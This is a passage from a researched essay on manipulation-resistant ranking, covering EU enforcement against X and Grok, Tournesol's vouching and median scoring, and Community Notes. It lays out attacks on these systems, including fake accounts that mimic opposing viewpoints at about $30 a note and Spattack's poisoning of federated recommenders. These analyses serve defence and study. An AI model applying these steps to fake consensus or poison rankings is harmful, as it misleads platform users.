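An obvious weakness of the risk assessments is that the platform writes them and can decide what to include. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, the AI chatbot built into the service. She argues that they should have, since Grok is either part of X or a related system. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. One of X's reports had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

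On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok. This includes whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before introducing Grok's features, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also extended an investigation of X's recommender that it had begun in December 2023. The extension covers X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the older case also concerns how X handles reports of illegal content.

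On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle still described the Grok investigation as undecided, and the recommender case appears to be open too. The Commission has moved further with TikTok. In November, it provisionally found that TikTok's feed breached the DSA.

The Commission has already fined X once, imposing a €120 million penalty on 5 December 2025 in the first decision of its kind under the DSA. Pingen lists three breaches. The blue checkmark misled users by suggesting that X had verified an account holder's identity when the person had only paid. X's public archive of advertisements lacked important information, such as who had paid for them. And X had failed to give researchers effective access to public data. None of these findings concerns how X ranks posts, but the last two concern outsiders' ability to examine the platform.

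X appealed the fine and called the investigation "incomplete and superficial" in a statement quoted in The Brussels Times' *X appeals €120m EU fine over digital services breaches*. In September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support X's case at the EU's General Court, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The Commission said it was ready to defend the fine.

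X also has to correct the breaches while the case continues. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the company has promised to process researchers' applications faster, provide public data free of charge and stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from collecting such data automatically. This should make studies of public posts easier, though it doesn't give researchers the ranking weights or a record of what each user saw.

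X has six months from 16 July 2026 to make these changes, and must then submit an external audit of them. In June, the Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had advised that X's audit measures and the plan as a whole were insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan a month later, after clarifying several points that X must consider when carrying it out.

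## What can be built that trusts neither the accounts nor the operator?

Regulation can force an operator to reveal more about its recommender, but the operator still runs it. Some designers have tried to build rankings that depend less on the honesty of accounts or the operator. These designs limit how much each account can change the ranking, and let outsiders check it, replace it or withhold their data from it.

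Tournesol, a website run by a Swiss association, does some of each. Volunteers compare YouTube videos, and the site combines their judgments into a list of videos that deserve a wider audience. By September 2024, over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of about 35,000 videos. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the software behind the site. Hoang also proved the theorem about poisoned training in models with many parameters.

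### From comparisons to scores

Tournesol shows a contributor two videos and asks which one it should recommend more widely, and how strongly, on a scale from −10 to 10. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) explain in *Tournesol*, an earlier paper on the site, why the site doesn't ask for star ratings. A maths video reviewed by very rigorous people could score lower on reliability than a sloppier video reviewed by relaxed ones. Contributors might also abuse the ends of a star scale.

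The software, Solidago, then works in six steps:

1. It gives each account a trust score from 0 to 1.
2. It turns trust scores into voting rights for each video.
3. It works out each person's own scores from that person's comparisons.
4. It puts everyone's scores on a common scale.
5. It combines them into one score per video.
6. It converts the result to a number between −100 and 100.

In step 3, a larger gap between two videos' scores corresponds to a stronger preference. A gap of 1 matches an average judgment of about 3 out of 10, and a gap of 5 matches about 8. The program finds the scores that best fit all of the person's judgments. Under this model, judging a video more favourably provably never lowers the score it gets from that person.

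### Vouching with a limit

Douceur showed that without a central authority, a system can't reliably tell a crowd from one person with many accounts. Tournesol starts with people whose email address comes from an organisation where nobody can easily open accounts in bulk, such as the World Health Organization. These people can vouch for others, and trust spreads through their vouches:

trust = starting trust + 0.8 × Σ [voucher's trust / (5 + number of people the voucher vouches for)]

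The sum runs over everyone who has vouched for the account. Starting trust is 1 for people with an approved email address and 0 for everyone else, and no account's trust can exceed 1.

A fully trusted person who vouches for one friend gives her 0.8/6, or 0.13. Vouching for five friends gives each of them 0.08, so the first friend loses only 0.05 when the other four join. Vouching for 1,000 fake accounts gives them a combined 0.8. Those accounts can vouch for more fakes, but at least a fifth of the trust is lost at every step. Hoang and colleagues proved that one person's vouches can add at most four times that person's own trust to the whole network, however many fakes they let in.

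Tournesol's users wanted untrusted accounts to have some influence, so Solidago distributes extra voting rights for each video, up to a total of 2 plus a tenth of the combined trust of the people who compared it. If 30 fully trusted people and 1,000 untrusted accounts compare the same video, the untrusted accounts share 5 votes.

### One liar among eleven

Step 5 combines people's scores with a regularised median. Leaving out an allowance for uncertainty in each person's scores, the formula is:

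combined score = the m that minimises m²/(2L) + Σ wᵤ × |m − xᵤ|

Here xᵤ is person u's score for the video and wᵤ is that person's voting right, which is at most 1. Tournesol sets L to 0.1.

The sum alone would give an ordinary weighted median. The m² term adds a pull towards zero, and at the minimum the pulls balance:

m = L × (voting rights of people whose score is above m − voting rights of people whose score is below m)

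This version of the equation assumes that nobody's score is exactly m. It counts whether each person's score is above or below m, not how far away it is, so one person can move the combined score by at most L × wᵤ, or 0.1.

Suppose ten honest people score a video, five giving it 1 and five giving it −1. An eleventh person then lies to promote it.

| Score from the eleventh person | Mean | Ordinary median | Regularised median |
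|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 90.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

The liar can push the mean as far as she likes. She can push the ordinary median only to 1, but that is still a big jump, because her score breaks a tie. The regularised median moves by 0.1 whatever score she gives. If all ten honest people had scored the video 0.3, she could not have moved it at all.

The cap also limits the scores of videos that honest users like. A video that only two people have compared can score at most 0.2, which Tournesol displays as 19.6, and the site recommends nothing below 20. This threshold also stops fake accounts from promoting a video that no trusted person has compared, because they share two votes in total, however many of them there are. If one fully trusted user helps them, the maximum score rises to about 30 and the threshold no longer stops them.

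### What Tournesol leaves open

Solidago's individual steps have proven limits, but Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no security guarantee for the whole pipeline. The 0.1 cap covers only a person's direct effect on a video's score. Step 4 calibrates everyone against up to 100 of the most active trusted contributors, so each of those contributors also affects how the program stretches other people's scores. Nobody has worked out how large these effects could be in total.

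The test with artificial data is only partly reassuring because it had just 30 users, everyone with starting trust was honest, and the dishonest users simply held the opposite of the honest users' shared preferences. Lowering L protected the scores better but made them less accurate when most users were honest, so an operator has to guess how much dishonesty to expect when choosing L.

Tournesol also avoids personal recommendation, the hardest part of the problem. Contributors affect only the videos they have compared, and the site calculates one set of scores for everybody. Users can give more weight to criteria such as reliability or entertainment, but the site doesn't infer their tastes from other people's. That would require collaborative filtering, which has few security guarantees according to Hoang and colleagues, who list a Byzantine-resilient version as an open problem.

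They have not removed the operator either. Tournesol publishes its code and many of the comparisons, so outsiders can recalculate part of the ranking. But contributors can keep comparisons private, for instance if they fear retaliation from an employer. Solidago gives private comparisons half weight because outsiders cannot audit them. The association also chose the trusted email domains by hand, at least in 2021, and its server still does the calculations.

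### Agreement between opposed groups

In practice, Tournesol replaces the median with roughly the 20th percentile, so that a video that half the contributors love and half hate ranks below one that nearly everyone likes. In a test on 484 videos with many comparisons, the videos that fell furthest in the ranking when the researchers changed the percentile were political or dealt with polarising subjects such as eating meat.

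X's Community Notes rewards agreement more directly. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other contributors rate the notes, and X shows the public only those that people with different views find helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google have introduced similar systems. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) described the method when it was still a Twitter pilot. An earlier version required 84% of a note's ratings to be positive, a threshold that a large enough group on one side could reach.

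The newer method borrows the learned vectors of collaborative filtering. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n as:

prediction = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- iᵤ is how lenient this user is.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the user and the note, each a single number. In practice they mostly reflect political orientation.
- iₙ is the note's remaining helpfulness, after the other parts have explained as much as they can.

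An ordinary recommender would use fᵤ × fₙ to find notes that suit each user. Community Notes instead judges the note by iₙ. Training minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large parameter values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for μ and the i terms and 0.03 for the f terms. The basic rule publishes a note if iₙ is above 0.40 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

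The difference in penalties defeats a one-sided campaign. Suppose viewpoints run from −1 to 1, and a "helpful" rating leaves 0.8 to explain after subtracting μ and the user's leniency. If all raters are at 1 and call the note helpful, the penalties favor explaining their ratings mostly by viewpoint, with fₙ at 0.65 and iₙ at 0.13. A thousand more raters at 1 would make almost no difference. If half the raters are at 1 and half at −1, viewpoint can't explain why they agree, so iₙ rises to 0.70 and X publishes the note.

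Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes chosen this way were significantly less likely to reshare the posts. But agreement is slow and rare. By January 2025, contributors had written 1.85 million notes, of which 7.9% had "helpful" status and 88% needed more ratings. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before a note is published, by which time most people who will see the post have seen it.

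### Faking both sides

A group could still open accounts on both sides, and *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) shows how, using X's published code and ratings. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes for X.

In the first phase, the attacker picks a political position for each account, predicts how someone with that position would rate each note, and rates accordingly. This works because an account's viewpoint depends only on the notes it has rated. A small model trained on public data can estimate a note's viewpoint from its text. In a simulation, 100 accounts rated 100 notes each, and their viewpoints ended up spread between −0.4 and 0.4. In the second phase, these apparently opposed accounts all support the same note.

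The researchers then calculated how many notes under two weeks old the attacker could push over the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings.

| Notes with a helpfulness score (iₙ) below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all unpublished notes) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

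The paper's headline figure of 10.7% is based on more extreme accounts than the simulation produced. For accounts like the simulated ones, the figure is 7.0%. The worst notes were safe in both cases.

The analysis also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score, even without fake accounts. With raters' viewpoints fixed, the model in effect fits a straight line to a note's ratings plotted against those viewpoints. The line's slope is fₙ and its height at viewpoint zero is iₙ. Suppose nine people at −0.5 call a note helpful, which gives it an iₙ of 0.33. A tenth person at −1 then calls it unhelpful. The line now slopes up from the low rating at −1 toward the high ratings at −0.5, so it is higher at zero, and iₙ rises to 0.58. X's live version applies the penalties differently, which would make the effect much smaller for a note with so few ratings. Tournesol's step 3 prevents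 this reversal for each contributor's own scores.

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating one note at $30.50. Ten accounts need ten phone numbers at about $3 a month each, and ten ratings take 50 cents of labor. This figure leaves out X's other safeguards. X requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, which the attack already supplies. It also looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes, which would make a long campaign harder. Once a manipulated note appears in public, genuine contributors may also vote it down.

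In response, X added a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. If X asks a random 1% of contributors, the attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts to get enough of them into the sample, which would cost around $3,000 a note. However, this defence gives some power back to the operator, because X decides whom to ask.

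### Raters who bury good notes

Blocking agreement may be easier than faking it. Truong and colleagues ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings by 10,750 users, some of whom deliberately marked down good notes. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without needing to coordinate, the system published no helpful notes. A filter is supposed to remove raters who often disagree with the final outcome, but there were enough bad raters to determine that outcome.

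A group that attacked only notes with one political leaning could suppress nearly all the helpful ones and leave other notes untouched if it made up about 20% of raters. As few as 5% were enough if users were polarised and mostly rated notes from their own side.

These are large groups, since 5% of the roughly 1.15 million raters in X's data would be more than 57,000 accounts. In the simulation, bad raters spread their ratings over many notes, whereas a campaign against one note could concentrate them. Even when all the simulated raters were honest, the algorithm left at least 30% of the helpful notes unpublished.

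Tournesol's percentile has a similar weakness, because any rule that requires broad agreement gives a determined minority something like a veto. If a score has to satisfy all but the most critical fifth of contributors, a group with slightly more than a fifth of the votes can keep a video's score low.

In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) describe another weakness of the model, which gives careful and careless raters the same influence once it has accounted for ideology. They propose a version that also accounts for rater quality, intended to need fewer ratings and resist manipulation better.

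### Training on users' own devices

Tournesol and Community Notes publish data so that people can check the operator, although in X's case the same data helped the researchers plan an attack. Federated recommenders go the other way and keep the data from the operator. They train like this:

1. The server sends the current item vectors and other shared parts of the model to users' devices.
2. Each device trains on its owner's history and updates the owner's vector, which never leaves the device.
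3. The device sends back the changes it would make to the shared parts.
4. The server combines the changes from many devices and starts another round.

The operator never receives a list of what anyone watched or bought, so it has no history to inspect for signs of fraud. In an ordinary system, an attacker has to invent plausible clicks, but here a fake device can directly send whatever changes to the model would help the attacker most.

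*Spattack* uses this freedom to target a particular group, such as older people who might buy a health supplement. The attacker picks a few items that the group tends to use and builds artificial user vectors around them, then builds a second set of vectors to represent everyone else. The fake devices send changes that move the promoted item's vector towards the first set and away from the second. The attacker doesn't need access to anyone's history, because the server sends every device the shared parts of the model.

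The table shows the share of users whose top 5 or top 10 recommendations included the promoted item, counting only users who had not already used it.

| Dataset | Fake users | Exposure in top 5, target group | Exposure in top 5, other users | Exposure in top 10, other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 6,040 users | 0.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| MovieLens, 943 users | 0.2% | 100% | 6.3% | 38.4% |
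| Steam, 3,753 users | 0.2% | 100% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

These ratios amount to roughly two to eight fake users. Overall accuracy barely changed. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the percentages in the paper are consistent with target groups of only 7 people in the smaller film dataset and 61 on Steam. The top-ten figures also show that the attack affected many people outside the target group, especially on Steam.

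The server can still examine the changes it receives, and the researchers tried seven ways to do this. Taking the median of the proposed changes weakened the attack on the film data, but it also discarded most of what honest devices had sent, which made recommendations worse. It stopped working once fake users reached about 1%. Another defence, Bulyan, sometimes made the attack stronger. Few honest devices propose changes to a rarely used item, so a filter that weakens those few changes can let the fake ones determine the item's update.

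### Why encryption hides fake profiles

This conflict is older than federated recommenders. *Privacy-preserving and yet Robust Collaborative Filtering Recommender as a Service* (Tang, 2019) reviewed systems that calculate recommendations from encrypted ratings. Fraud detectors need to read people's ratings, which encryption prevents. One earlier design had users prove cryptographically that each hidden rating was within the permitted range. Such a proof catches a rating of 500 stars, but it doesn't catch fake profiles, because they use ordinary ratings.

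Privacy and robustness also support each other in some ways. Keeping real users' preferences private makes it harder for an attacker to design good fake accounts, and limiting fake accounts gives the attacker fewer chances to extract private information from the recommendations those accounts receive. So an operator can't simply drop privacy to gain security.

Tang prefers to train the model only on ratings from a set of experts, which the operator can read and screen for fakes. Ordinary users send their ratings in encrypted form and get recommendations back. Their ratings never enter the training data, so fake accounts would not change anyone else's recommendations. Tang reports that an earlier system of this kind was almost as accurate as the best ordinary ones.

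Someone still has to choose the experts, who gain the influence that everyone else gives up. People with unusual tastes may find no expert who shares them. Tang also assumes that the operator has a financial reason to follow the protocol, and says that without it neither privacy nor robustness is certain. One of the two encrypted methods the paper proposes uses an outside company to help with the calculations, and it protects users only if that company and the operator don't share what they know with each other.

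### One credential per person

A personhood credential is another way to ease the conflict. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then gives her one. She can use it to open one account on each service without revealing her name. With a suitable cryptographic proof, each service sees a different pseudonym, so two services can't use the pseudonyms to link her accounts. A federated server could then accept only one device per person without reading anyone's history.

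This would make it safe to assume that each account belongs to one person. Michael Smith could not have run his network of streaming accounts by himself, and the attack on Community Notes would need ten people instead of ten phone numbers. Guarantees that depend on the share of fake accounts, such as Yan and Van Roy's, would become much more useful.

A credential would not stop real people from lying. The Coupang employees who reviewed their company's products would all have qualified for one, and so would people who sell their engagement. People could also rent out their credentials, so the trade in fake accounts might continue at a slightly higher price.

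The issuer becomes another party to trust. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, and the services that accept them might never find out. The issuer also has to collect something that uniquely identifies each person. A government can use identity documents, but people may not want their government involved in what they read. The company World instead scans irises, which people can't replace if the data leaks.

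Strict checks also keep honest people out. Hoang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no reliable proof of personhood worked at scale, and that the email check on their own platform, Tournesol, excluded most potential contributors. Selvam and colleagues raise the same objection to stricter identity checks on X. Solidago lets unverified accounts take part but limits their combined vote. Where a system can implement this, it seems better than a strict entry requirement, because it gives some say to people who can't verify themselves, such as refugees without papers, without giving much influence to a thousand fake accounts.

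### Letting someone else rank

Users can also get their rankings from someone other than the company that hosts the content. Tournesol offers this on a small scale through a browser extension that shows its own recommendations to people who visit YouTube. YouTube does not control the order of these recommendations. The social network Bluesky builds the choice into its service by letting users subscribe to feeds that other people have programmed.

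Competition of this kind reduces the operator's power, since a user who suspects a hidden weight in one ranking can switch to another. But every outside ranker is a new operator with its own interests, and it has less data for detecting fake accounts. The host can use phone numbers, internet addresses and login behavior, while an independent ranker may see only public posts and likes. If the host shared its security data with every ranker, it would put users' privacy at risk. If it shared only a list of suspicious accounts, the rankers would have to trust the host's list.

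Few people use the opt-outs that already exist. According to officials, 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the non-personalised feed that European law requires it to offer. At that level, the option protects almost nobody and puts hardly any pressure on TikTok to improve its default feed.

Low use doesn't prove that the other 99.8% are happy with the default, since some may not know the alternative exists and others may have found it dull. About a quarter of participants in the X experiment already used the chronological feed, perhaps because posts from accounts they follow are a more attractive alternative than unpersonalized videos.

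A feed that doesn't profile users isn't necessarily harder for fake accounts to manipulate, either. If it ranks items by overall popularity, fake activity can still push them up the ranking. In Li and colleagues' simulations with film and music data, manipulated items gained about as much under a plain popularity ranking as under one that also considered each user's tastes. Someone who left a personalised feed to escape the operator's influence could be more exposed to manipulation by people who buy likes.
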